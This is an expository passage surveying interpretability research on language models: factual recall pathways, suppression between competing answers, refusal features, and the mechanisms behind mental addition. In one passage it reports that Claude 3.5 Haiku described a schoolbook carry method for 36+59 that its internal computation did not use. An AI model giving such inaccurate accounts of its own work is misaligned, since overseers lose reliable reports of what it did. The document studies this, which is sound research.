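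Relation heads, by contrast, raise the scores of many answers of the requested kind. On the sport prompt, the most important relation head ranked "soccer" sixth, "tennis" ninth and "basketball" only 31st. The MLPs at the last position also raise the scores of a whole category, without favoring the correct answer. For the country of the Eiffel Tower, their second-highest token was the beginning of "Burkina Faso".

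Mixed heads take substantial information from both parts of the prompt. The next table shows how much one mixed head added to each of three logits for the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of".

| Token | From "Michael Jordan" | From "plays the sport of" | Total from this head |
|---|---|---|---|
| basketball | 0.397 | 1.026 | 1.427 |
| games | about 0.27 | 1.082 | 1.354 |
| sports | 0.344 | 0.990 | 1.340 |

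Chughtai and colleagues don't list the 0.27, which is the difference between the other two figures in its row. The relation alone would put "games" ahead by 0.056. The name puts "basketball" ahead by about 0.12, which reverses the order. The final lead of 0.073 raises the odds of "basketball" against "games" by only about 8 per cent, so a confident answer needs many such contributions.

Across all the prompts, subject heads supplied 18 per cent of the right answer's logit, relation heads 24 per cent, mixed heads 27 per cent and MLPs 30 per cent. This calculation leaves out a few components that lower the right answer's logit.

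The researchers also deleted each group's direct contribution to the logits. They left its effects on later components in place, so that backup heads wouldn't compensate. They report the results as average losses, and a loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the right answer. Converted back into typical probabilities, the results for two relations are:

| Deleted contribution | "… has the capital city of" | "… plays the sport of" |
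|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 51% |
| Subject heads | 9% | 45% |
| Relation heads | 1.3% | 9% |
| Mixed heads | 7% | 5% |
| MLPs | 1.1% | 1.9% |

Some fall is unsurprising, since all four groups raise the right answer's logit by definition or on average. The differences between relations are more informative. Subject heads matter much more for capitals than for sports. For a third relation, the main nutrient in a food, deleting the relation heads raised the loss by only 11 per cent. The additive account therefore doesn't give a single combination of contributions that applies to every fact.

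Chughtai and colleagues suggest that models might work this way because adding up many shallow circuits can do about as well as a longer chain of computation, in fewer steps. If so, parallel contributions would help to explain why recalling a fact needs no written reasoning. But they call this speculation, and their experiments don't test it.

### Reading out a fact with one matrix

There is separate evidence that the last part of recall is simple. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tried to replace everything between the enriched subject and the answer with a single formula:

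o ≈ βWs + b

Here s is the representation of the subject at an intermediate layer, and o is the final vector from which the model predicts the next token. Each relation has its own matrix W and vector b. To find W, the researchers measured how small changes in s affect o and averaged the results over eight examples. W underestimates the size of the changes, so the number β, which is the same for all relations, corrects for this.

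The tests covered 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J. For 48 per cent of them, the formula matched the model's answer for most subjects. It did much worse on the subject's initial token vectors, so it depends on the enrichment. For the sport an athlete plays, it worked from layer 7 to layer 17 of GPT-J's 28 layers.

The researchers also used the formula in reverse to calculate how s would have to change for the model to give a different answer. For example, they could alter the representation of Miles Davis so that the model would say he plays the guitar. These edits succeeded for many relations, which shows that the model uses the information the formula describes.

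In another test, they gave GPT-J a false statement twice, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", then had it complete the statement a third time. The model gave the true answer on only 2 per cent of nearly 12,000 prompts. But the formula, applied to the last mention of the subject, ranked the true answer first in 54 per cent of cases. A fact can therefore be available at the subject even when the model outputs something else. The next section covers how competition between answers leads to the false output.

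The formula fits some facts poorly. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but the formula never matched more than 6 per cent of its answers. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there may be too many possible names for a single layer to hold in linear form, so the model may need several layers to find the answer.

Where the formula works, it shows that reading out the fact requires nothing more complicated than a weighted sum. It doesn't show whether the model does this in one step or several, because several linear steps in a row are equivalent to one.

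### Whether the relation has to come first

The three-stage account and the additive account differ on the order of events. If the relation determines what the heads extract from the subject, extraction is a serial step that cannot start until the relation has arrived. If subject heads and relation heads just add their contributions, neither needs the other to finish first. Geva and colleagues found that the relation matters in earlier layers, which is compatible with both accounts.

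In Pythia-2.8b, most of the evidence supports addition. Only a handful of subject heads changed their attention depending on the request, such as one that attended more to the subject on prompts requesting a country or city. When the researchers replaced the outputs of the five strongest relation heads with those from a prompt about another athlete, performance on the sport prompts didn't fall on average, so these outputs don't seem to depend on the athlete's name.

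However, in Pythia-6.9b, a larger model from the same family, one head attended only to the relation but favoured "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. When Chughtai and colleagues stopped the relation's words from attending to the name, the head began to favour the same sports for every athlete. Information about the athlete had evidently moved first to the word "sport" and then to the end of the prompt. This adds a serial step, and Chughtai and colleagues expect more sophisticated circuits of this sort in larger models.

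The linear formula provides another way to compare the accounts. If the relation only added a contribution, it would change b, while W would stay the same for every question. Hernandez and colleagues estimated a separate W for each relation and didn't compare them with a shared one. But the 2026 experiments of Niwa and colleagues suggest that a shared W would fail. Changing the relation had a much larger effect on which heads read the subject than changing the year did. Deleting what the relation-sensitive heads took from the subject also made the models miss some questions they had answered correctly.

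In the same experiments, information about the year reached the answer by two routes, through the subject's representation and directly from the year to the last position. Both routes contributed on most prompts, and their contributions added together. The answer is therefore still a sum of parallel contributions, but some of them depend on the question.

### Several layers to enrich a subject

The enrichment also takes several steps. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B for the smallest set of layers that has to process a subject before the model can answer.

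For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they first copied Merkel's representation from one layer into all later layers, which stops further processing at her position. The earliest layer they could copy from with the model still answering "German" marks the end of the lookup. They then tried to skip as many of the preceding layers as possible, filling the skipped layers with activations from the same sentence about Bill Gates so that any information leaking from them would favour "English". In their illustration, going straight from the initial token vectors to layer 5 fails, but a path through layers 4 and 8 works.

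For most facts, the path contained more than one layer, skipped others and ended in the early to middle part of the network. Each layer on the path needed the output of the one before, and recall failed if any of them was missing. This is the clearest evidence that recall is partly serial. It also suggests that the path is much shorter than the full stack of layers, which fits the idea that simple facts need few serial steps.

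Most facts also had at least one alternative path, which was longer and ran deeper into the network. The model uses the shorter path in an undisturbed run, so the alternatives are evidence of redundancy rather than of extra parallel contributions to the normal answer. Like backup heads, they make it harder to show that a particular layer stores a fact.

### Newer and larger models

*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the three stages as the standard picture and the additive results as a refinement of it. Much of the evidence for this picture comes from small, old models. The experiments behind the three stages used GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-J (2021), and most of the work on linear maps also used GPT-J. Chughtai and colleagues briefly checked GPT-2, GPT-J and other Pythia models and found the same types of head, but their detailed results come from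 106 handwritten prompts on Pythia-2.8b.

The role of the early MLPs may depend on the model family. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models with up to 14 billion parameters on 100 facts each. They added noise to the subject and then restored the activations of one component at a time. In the GPT and Llama models, restoring early MLPs helped most. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, restoring early attention layers also had a large effect.

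Not all of their other tests support this. When they cut off the attention layers that had seemed most important in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the restored effect shrank by only 8 per cent, whereas cutting off the MLPs shrank it by 84 per cent. When they deleted each component's output, early attention again seemed important in most Qwen models. Choe and colleagues think the first test understates attention's importance because information can take another route. It is still unclear how much attention and MLPs each contribute to enrichment in Qwen models, although the last token of the subject matters early in every family they tested.

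The best evidence for parallel recall in a much more capable model is still Claude 3.5 Haiku's attribution graph for the Michael Jordan question, which covers only one prompt.

Behavioural tests cover far more models, though they can't show the mechanism. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) measured how well models recall scholarly references. Across 16 models from four families, the number of parameters and the frequency of the topic in the training data together explained about 60 per cent of the variation in recall quality. The relationship extended to a set of 38 models, including closed ones. Larger models improved mainly on less-cited work, for which small models tended to invent references. Like the name of the minor medieval bishop, these references are hard to recall because they are rare, though a larger model can make up for some of that rarity.

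## How competing answers suppress one another (2022 to 2026)

A model can have a fact available and still give a different answer, as GPT-J did when it repeated that England's capital is Oslo. Explaining this requires looking at how the candidate answers affect one another, and researchers use "competition" to mean three different things.

The weakest form of suppression comes from the softmax, where "Lyon" loses probability because the logit for "Paris" has risen. A medical question that Lindsey and colleagues put to Claude 3.5 Haiku may involve nothing more. The prompt described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and pain below the ribs, and asked which other symptom to check for. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active alongside features for gallbladder disease, and the model chose visual disturbances, a sign of preeclampsia. When the researchers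 inhibited the preeclampsia features, the model chose decreased appetite, which fits gallbladder disease. This switch could happen even if neither set of features had suppressed the other.

The other two are direct suppression, which lowers a candidate's logit, and upstream suppression, which weakens whatever would have raised it. Both occur in the best-studied language model circuit.

### Mary, John and the negative heads

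In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. They gave it unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". The model scored the right name above the other one 99.3 per cent of the time. The average gap was 3.56 logits, or odds of about 35 to 1.

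Several heads detect that "John" has already appeared. Four others carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers another group, the name movers, away from "John". The name movers then attend mostly to "Mary" and raise its logit. To test this, the researchers replaced the four heads' input to the name movers with the same heads' activations from sentences about three unrelated people. The name movers then paid more attention to the first "John" and less to "Mary". So "John" loses mainly because the name movers hardly copy it. This upstream suppression is serial because the model has to detect the repetition before it can steer the name movers, and steer them before they copy the right name.

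Two more heads, L10H7 and L11H10 (layer and head, both counted from zero), attend to the right answer, "Mary", as the name movers do, but lower its logit. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers and guessed that they help the model hedge, since training penalises confident mistakes heavily.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found a more general explanation by studying L10H7 on ordinary web text. Given the phrase "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers predict a second "love", because words that have appeared once in a text often appear again. At the word "and", L10H7 picks up this prediction, attends back to the earlier "love" and lowers the logit for "love". This makes "war" more likely without raising its logit. If the only candidates were "love" and "war", with invented logits of 3 and 2, "love" would start with 73 per cent of the probability.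 If the head then lowered the logit for "love" by 2, "war" would have 73 per cent instead.

The head's weights fit this description. For 95.7 per cent of the vocabulary, when the model is predicting a token, the head attends more to an earlier copy of that token than to any other token. For 84.7 per cent, attending to a token makes that token's logit one of the ten that fall most.

To measure how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression explains, McDougall and colleagues built a stripped-down version of the head. This version could use only the 5 per cent of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and could only lower those tokens' logits. They compared the model's output probabilities with the original ones, once with this version in place and once with the head's direct effect removed. The stripped-down head changed the output only 23.1 per cent as much as removal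 did, so copy suppression accounts for 76.9 per cent of the head's effect. That is an unusually complete explanation for a component of a language model, though we still can't tell from it when the head will act or how strongly. The researchers also found heads of this type in GPT-2 Medium, and weaker ones in the Pythia models.

This explains the odd behaviour on the sentence about Mary. The name movers predict "Mary", which is already in the text, so L10H7 lowers its score, as it would for "love". The head does this when the leading prediction has already appeared in the text, whether or not that prediction is right. This makes GPT-2 small less overconfident, though McDougall and colleagues think that could be a side effect and not the reason training produced the head. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues often found late features that seem similar, becoming active just before a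 particular word, such as "Austin", and lowering that word's score. They suspect these features regulate confidence but are unsure of their exact role.

Copy suppression probably matters little for the question about France. "Paris" isn't in the question, so a head like L10H7 could at most help by lowering the logit for "France".

### A remembered fact against a false statement

When a prompt contradicts what a model learned in training, two answers compete. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) told models, for example, that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for the capital of Poland. They paired 248 countries and territories with one another's capitals, which gave nearly 63,000 prompts. One of the models, Pythia-1.4b, gave the capital learned in training 43 per cent of the time and the one from the prompt 26 per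 cent.

The more often a country appeared in the training text, the more often the model gave the remembered capital. It accepted a well-known false capital, such as Beijing, less often than an obscure one, such as Palikir. Larger models, up to the 2.8 billion parameters tested, gave the remembered answer more often, and this tendency appeared first for the most common countries.

Yu and colleagues then calculated how much each of the model's 384 attention heads contributed to the gap between the two logits. One head in layer 15 consistently favoured the remembered city. When they multiplied its output by −0.7, the share of answers taken from the prompt rose from 26 to 86.2 per cent, and remembered answers fell to 4 per cent. The negative multiplier reversed the head's contribution, so that it counted against "Warsaw" at 70 per cent of its original strength. The experiment therefore shows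 that this head can control the outcome, but probably overstates how much it normally contributes.

It was harder to make the model give remembered answers more often. Turning the same head up raised their share only from 43 to 50 per cent, perhaps because the MLPs hold much of the knowledge. The head also specialised in geography. When the same settings were used on facts about other subjects, such as which company makes a product, both kinds of answer became less common and more of the output was invalid.

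*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used a wider range of facts, with prompts like "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small ranked the false word above the true one in 96 per cent of 10,000 prompts. Pythia-6.9b gave the true word 30 per cent of the time.

The strongest support for "Apple" in GPT-2 small came from L10H7 and L11H10, the two heads that lower "Mary". Together they accounted for about 70 per cent of the total push against the false word. They attended to "Google" and lowered its logit, without particularly raising the logit of "Apple". Deleting both heads reduced the share of true answers from 4.1 to 0.7 per cent, while a fivefold increase in the attention they paid to the false word raised it to 50 per cent. The same increase in three heads of Pythia-6.9b also resulted in 50 per cent true answers.

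Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues repeated these experiments in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025). Ortu and colleagues had meant to keep only facts that the model completed correctly without the false statement, but GPT-2 small did so for just 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts. The main results held under a stricter selection, but the outcome depended heavily on the wording. In a second set of prompts, a question such as "What company developed iPhone?" replaced the repeated sentence. The table shows how many prompts ended each way in GPT-2 small, before and after the fivefold increase in attention. The last column is the total minus the other two outcomes.

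| Prompt ends with | Attention | True answer | False answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sentence | Unchanged | 304 | 5,794 | 0 |
| Repeated sentence | Increased | 2,722 | 3,177 | 199 |
| Question | Unchanged | 2,158 | 2,171 | 0 |
| Question | Increased | 2,751 | 175 | 1,403 |

Changing the sentence to a question raised the number of true answers about as much as changing the heads did. Much of the false answer's apparent strength therefore came from the model's tendency to complete a repeated sentence in the same way. The last row is the most informative about suppression, because the false answer lost 1,996 prompts while the true answer gained only 593. Lowering a competing answer's score helps whichever candidate ranks next, which may not be the true answer. The true answer still needs its own support, of the kind the additive account of recall describes.

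The effect also varied by subject and was strongest for cars and electronics, where the product's name often contains the answer, as in "Honda Aviator". In most other subjects, the false word still usually won after the change. In Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, Dotsinski and colleagues found no small group of heads that controlled the outcome. Their best interventions raised the share of true answers only from 15 to 22 per cent. Either more heads share the work in that model, or the logit lens fails to identify the heads responsible.

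### Refusing by default

In all these experiments, the competing answers were two words of the same kind. A chat model also has to choose between answering and declining to answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model has no information about such a person and said so with an apology. Features for sport were active and promoted naming one, but a parallel pathway promoting an apology outweighed them.

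That pathway centres on a group of "can't answer" features. They are on by default because features that respond to any user-assistant conversation activate them. A second group, for unfamiliar names, is on by default whenever a name appears and activates the first group further. The model's default is therefore to decline every question of this kind.

When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" group. The support for "basketball" then determines the output. This is upstream suppression again, but here it reduces support for refusing, without needing to reduce support for other sports.

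The researchers tested this in the original model. Turning on the known-answer features in the Batkin question made the model name apparently random sports, including chess. Turning them down in the Jordan question sometimes produced words such as "Underspecified". But activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

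A model that recognises a name but doesn't know the answer can make a confident error. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. Several of the known-entity and known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they inhibited the "can't answer" features. With those suppressed, the model named a paper that was plausible for someone in that field. When the researchers strongly inhibited the known-answer features, the model eventually declined to answer. It declined without any intervention when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the researchers, whose name did not activate the known-answer features.

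Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. Using sparse autoencoders, they looked for features that were active on the last token of names in one group but not the other. The features that best separated the groups were in the middle layers and worked for all four types of name. The feature for unknown names responded to the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and to an invented Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine".

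They then asked Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the unknown-name direction to the residual stream made the model decline to answer almost every time. Changing the weights so that no component could write in that direction made refusals much rarer. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals slightly and led the model to make up facts about a nonexistent player called Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and the added vectors were about twice the length of the residual stream vector.

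The autoencoders were trained on the base model, before Google trained it to hold conversations, yet the features also controlled refusals in the chat version. Later training apparently repurposed an existing signal. The unknown-name direction also reduces how much later heads attend to the name. Those heads normally extract facts such as the athlete's sport or the film's director, so the direction interferes with recall as well as making a refusal more likely.

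This is the best available explanation of why a chat model answers a familiar question without hesitation. "France" is a very familiar name, so if Claude treats countries as it treats athletes, little of the default refusal remains by the time it answers. But the alternative to "basketball" in these experiments was an apology, which is also a direct answer. The mechanism therefore affects whether a model answers or declines, but not whether it can answer at once or needs to write out its reasoning.

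### What an ablation misses

Suppression also complicates the experiments researchers use to find pathways. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers at once, the gap between "Mary" and "John" shrank by only 5 per cent, though they had expected the model to fail. Eight backup heads now supplied much of the support for "Mary".

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so might favour networks with spare components. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter DeepMind model trained without dropout. They used factual prompts, such as one about which sport the baseball player Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's importance by how much its output directly raised the answer's logit, and by how far that logit fell when they replaced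 the layer's output with its output on a different prompt.

For most prompts and layers, the second number was smaller than the first. It should have been at least as large, because replacing a layer's output also disrupts later layers that rely on it. In one example, when the researchers replaced the output of attention layer 18, attention layer 20 raised the answer's logit more than it had before. They called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. On average, later layers made up for only part of the loss.

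A second process offset some of the loss. Late MLP layers in the intact model tended to lower the leading token's score, and they lowered it less after an ablation had weakened that token.

L10H7 does much the same in GPT-2 small. When the name movers are removed, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the two negative heads have less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues calculated that these heads account for 39 per cent of the self-repair in this task. The backup heads, by contrast, normally attend less to a name that the name movers are already copying, and they take over the copying when the name movers are removed.

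A backup head that takes over after an ablation is an alternative route to the answer, although the model hardly uses it in an undisturbed run. The answer may also survive partly because a negative head suppresses it less, which adds no route, so the whole recovery should not be counted as evidence of spare pathways. Both effects make the ablation understate the removed pathway's contribution. Measuring the pathway's direct contribution to the logits, as Chughtai and colleagues did for factual recall, avoids this problem but misses its effects through later layers.

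### Layers that partly cancel the one before

Copy suppression and the Hydra effect concern particular heads and layers. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found much broader opposition. They compared the directions of different layers' additions to the residual stream, on a scale where 0 is a right angle and −1 is the exact opposite. Neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, and some pairs reached −0.4. Layers further apart were mostly at right angles or in mild agreement. The pattern appeared in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, mainly in the first two thirds of the layers. It was absent from untrained models and developed during training.

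The later layer was reacting to the earlier one. When the researchers doubled what one layer had added, the next layer opposed it more strongly. The next layer removed almost all of what the previous layer had written along some directions, but increased it by about half along others.

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer adds several candidate features and the next, after gathering more context, removes the unsuitable ones. For example, at the "202" in "1,808,202", one layer might add "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove the first two. If this is right, features compete in nearly every forward pass, mostly over the meaning of the text and well before the model forms an answer. But the researchers did not test the idea, and nobody has yet identified the concepts that the layers cancel. The later layer may only be removing information that is no longer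 needed. GPT-2 doesn't show this pattern, so the pattern can't be copy suppression, which is best known from GPT-2.

### Does competition make an answer faster?

None of these experiments measured speed, and most of their findings suggest that competition doesn't increase it. Competition can't shorten the wait for a token, since every layer runs anyway. In the Batkin example, the losing answer would have been quicker to produce, since the name of a sport is much shorter than an apology.

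Suppression also doesn't obviously save serial steps. L10H7 can't suppress "love" until earlier layers have predicted it, and the known-answer features can't inhibit a refusal until the model has recognised the name. The extra steps may add little delay if other work continues in the meantime. Claude's features for Michael Jordan support "basketball" and inhibit the refusal along separate routes, so both can happen in parallel. This means only that competition need not delay the answer.

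Competition between answers doesn't seem to settle them early. In GPT-2 small, Ortu and colleagues found that the false word began to pull ahead of the true one only after the fifth of twelve layers. The two heads that most strongly opposed the false word are in the last two layers. If the competition is still unresolved at that point, the final answer could appear later than it would have without a rival.

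Suppression can change which answer a model produces in a single pass, for example by removing an unwanted repetition or an unnecessary refusal before the model writes anything. That makes direct answers more useful and may prevent some mistakes that the model would otherwise have to correct in writing. To show that competition makes answers faster, researchers would have to disable the suppression and find that the model then needed more layers or more written steps to reach the right answer. So far they have disabled it and recorded only which answer the model produced.

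## How a model adds two numbers without written steps (2023 to 2025)

A model names the capital of France by recalling a fact from its training, but it can't reliably add three-digit numbers by recall alone. There are 810,000 ordered pairs of these numbers, and few of their sums appear in any text, so the model has to compute. Addition is also convenient to study because researchers can test a model on every pair of numbers in a range and always know the right answer.

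### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues drew an attribution graph for the prompt "calc: 36+59=", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with 95. To find out what each feature in the graph responds to, they ran the model on all 10,000 sums from 0+0 to 99+99 and recorded how active the feature was at the equals sign. They displayed the results in a square "operand plot", with the first number along one side and the second along the other. A feature for sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band, because pairs with the same sum, such as 36+56 and 50+42, lie on the same diagonal. A feature for a first number near 36 appears as a stripe, and one for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" appears as a grid of points spaced ten apart.

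The graph has two main pathways, one that estimates the size of the answer and one that works out its last digit. In the first, features for adding something near 57 activate a feature for adding "something near 36 to something near 60", which activates a feature for a sum near 92. In the second, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a lookup feature for that pair of endings, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

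Only 95 fits both results well. Of the numbers that end in 5, it is 3 away from the estimate, while 85 is 7 away and 105 is 13 away. The estimate only has to be within 5 of the true sum, and with it the model doesn't need a separate carry from the ones to the tens.

The lookup features exist because of a limit on what a single layer can do. A neuron adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is above zero. Suppose that one neuron responded to every pair of digits with a sum of 5, including 1+4 and 2+3. Each digit contributes a fixed amount to the total, so

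total(1, 4) + total(2, 3) = total(1, 3) + total(2, 4)

If both totals on the left are above zero, at least one on the right must be too, so the neuron would also respond to 1+3 or 2+4, which are not 5. A unit for one particular pair of digits avoids this problem, and a later layer can combine several such units into "the sum is 5". Even the last digit of a small sum therefore takes at least two serial steps, so each pathway is a short chain of steps, although the pathways run in parallel with each other.

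### Changing the pathways

Anthropic's researchers tested the graph by suppressing groups of features, which meant setting them to the negative of their normal values. Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" weakened the lookup feature and the "ends in 5" feature, while the estimate near 92 stayed mostly intact. The model answered 98, which has the same last digit as 9+9. Suppressing "ends in 9" produced 91, though 6+6 would have given 92, so the model did not always use the remaining digit twice. Suppressing the features for the rough size of the two numbers weakened the estimate but did not affect the last-digit pathway.

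These interventions are better evidence for parallel pathways than most of the evidence from factual recall, because each one damaged a different and predictable part of the computation. However, they tested only one sum and held the model's attention patterns fixed.

The lookup feature is also active in texts that contain no plus sign. In a table of astronomical measurements, it was active where an observation had started at minute 6 and the previous ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number was likely to be 45. It was also active just before the year, 1995, in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, and adding the volume number to the year before that gives 1959 + 36 = 1995. The citation doesn't mention 1959, so the model has to supply it. The graph contains one set of features for journals founded around 1960 and another for journals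 founded in years ending in 0.

Lindsey and colleagues then replaced the lookup feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", and the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Suppressing the original feature had little direct effect on the output because most of its influence passed through the later features for the sum, as expected if the lookup is one step in a chain. Researchers still don't know how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition.

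### What the model says it did

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools, saying it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, "carried the 1", and then added the tens. But the graph for this conversational version of the question contained the same estimate and lookup features as before.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model learning to explain addition and learning to add in separate ways. It learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learns to add through training that rewards correct predictions, whether or not any text describes its method. A model's account of a computation it did not write out is therefore weak evidence of how the computation works, even when the account describes a valid method and the answer is right. Part of the model's account here was close to the truth, since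 it does look up 6+9, but nobody could have distinguished that part from the inaccurate claim about carrying without the graph.

This concerns explanations that a model gives after it answers. If it writes "6+9=15, carry the 1" before answering, it can use those words when generating later tokens, but whether it does is a separate question.

### Addition as a sum of waves

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) describe the same kind of computation very differently in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. They trained GPT-2 XL further on sums of two numbers up to 260, after which it got 99.74 per cent of new sums right. They measured how much each layer raised the logit of every number from 0 to 520, then used a Fourier transform to rewrite these measurements as a sum of regular waves. Long waves raised the logits of all numbers of roughly the right size, and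 short waves, with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, raised those of numbers with the right remainder when divided by the period. If the answer is 108, for example, a wave with period 2 raises the logit of every even number.

The table shows how such waves could produce the answer to 36+59. The strengths are invented, and each wave has a height of 1. The short waves peak at the correct answer, 95, but the long wave peaks at 92.

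| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 3.90 |
| 92 | −1 | −0.81 | −0.31 | 1 | −1.12 |
| 94 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 1.11 |
| 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 3.98 |
| 105 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.68 | 3.68 |

The short waves easily rule out 94 but can't separate 95 from 85. The long wave separates them, but only narrowly. If its peak fell below 90, the answer would be 85, which is off by 10. In real models, Zhou and colleagues found that 93 per cent of GPT-J's errors were multiples of 10, as were all of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's. These figures fit the wave account but don't prove it, since failing to carry a 1 would also produce an error of 10.

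The evidence from ablation is stronger. The researchers removed either the long or the short waves from the outputs of the attention layers, the MLPs or both. The table gives GPT-2 XL's accuracy after each removal.

| Removed from | Long waves removed | Short waves removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs only | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

Without the MLPs' long waves, the model tended to get the last digit right but miss by 10, 50 or 100. When the attention layers' short waves were removed instead, it missed by less than 6. The attention layers and the MLPs can partly compensate for each other on the short waves. Removing these waves from attention lowered accuracy by 21 percentage points and removing them from the MLPs lowered it by less than 2, but removing them from both lowered it by 73.

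Much of this ability comes from how the model represents numbers before it adds them. GPT-2 small, trained on sums from scratch, reached only 54 per cent accuracy. It reached 100 per cent when the researchers gave it fixed number vectors from a model trained on ordinary text, which already contained the short waves.

### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied individual neurons in Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Pythia-6.9b and GPT-J as the models performed the four basic operations on numbers they read as single tokens. In the smaller Llama model, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLPs in the second half of the network produce the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough for most of the model's performance.

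Each of these neurons responds to a simple pattern. On "226 − 68 =", one neuron responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Another might respond whenever the first number is even. No single neuron identifies 158, but many raise its logit slightly. The researchers sorted 91 per cent of the important neurons into types like these and called the collection a bag of heuristics.

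They then switched off all the neurons of one type. Average accuracy fell from 95 to 66 per cent on sums that fit the type's pattern, and fell less on other sums. The model still got most of the matching sums right because other types also supported the answer. In a second test, they used only a sum's numbers and result to predict which neurons should matter for it, then removed those neurons across several types at once. In Pythia-6.9b, removing 25 such neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero, while removing the same number of randomly chosen heuristic neurons did much less damage.

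The researchers had expected the method to fail on sums with fewer matching neurons, but the sums the model got wrong had more on average. Together, those neurons contributed somewhat less to the right answer, because some failed to activate when they should have or increased its score only weakly.

### The Clock method

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. They tested all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia-6.9b 77.2 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0 per cent. In all three models, nine quantities capture much of what the activations contain about a number a:

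a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each pair of cosine and sine gives a position on a circle, like the hand of a clock with T hours. Together with the straight line for a itself, the circles form a kind of helix. On the ten-hour clock, the hand for 36 points to 6. Moving it forward 59 hours takes it past the top several times and leaves it at 5, the last digit of the sum. On the hundred-hour clock, the same 59 hours take the hand from 36 to 95. No carry is needed, because complete turns don't change where a hand points.

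Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the models use these quantities by running GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number and inserting the activation for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the correct answer's logit by 8.34. Inserting an activation predicted from the nine quantities alone raised it by 7.21, while inserting one predicted from powers of the number raised it by 3.09. The helix therefore contains most of the information GPT-J needs about a number to add it.

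In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, attention heads mainly in layers 9 to 14 move the two helices to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and later MLPs turn it into logits. The researchers couldn't isolate the central operation in this process. They expect it to use an identity such as cos(a+b) = cos(a)cos(b) − sin(a)sin(b), but did not find the model computing those products. They also say the Clock may be one of several methods the models use, particularly in Llama, where the helix of the sum had less effect.

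### Whether the accounts conflict

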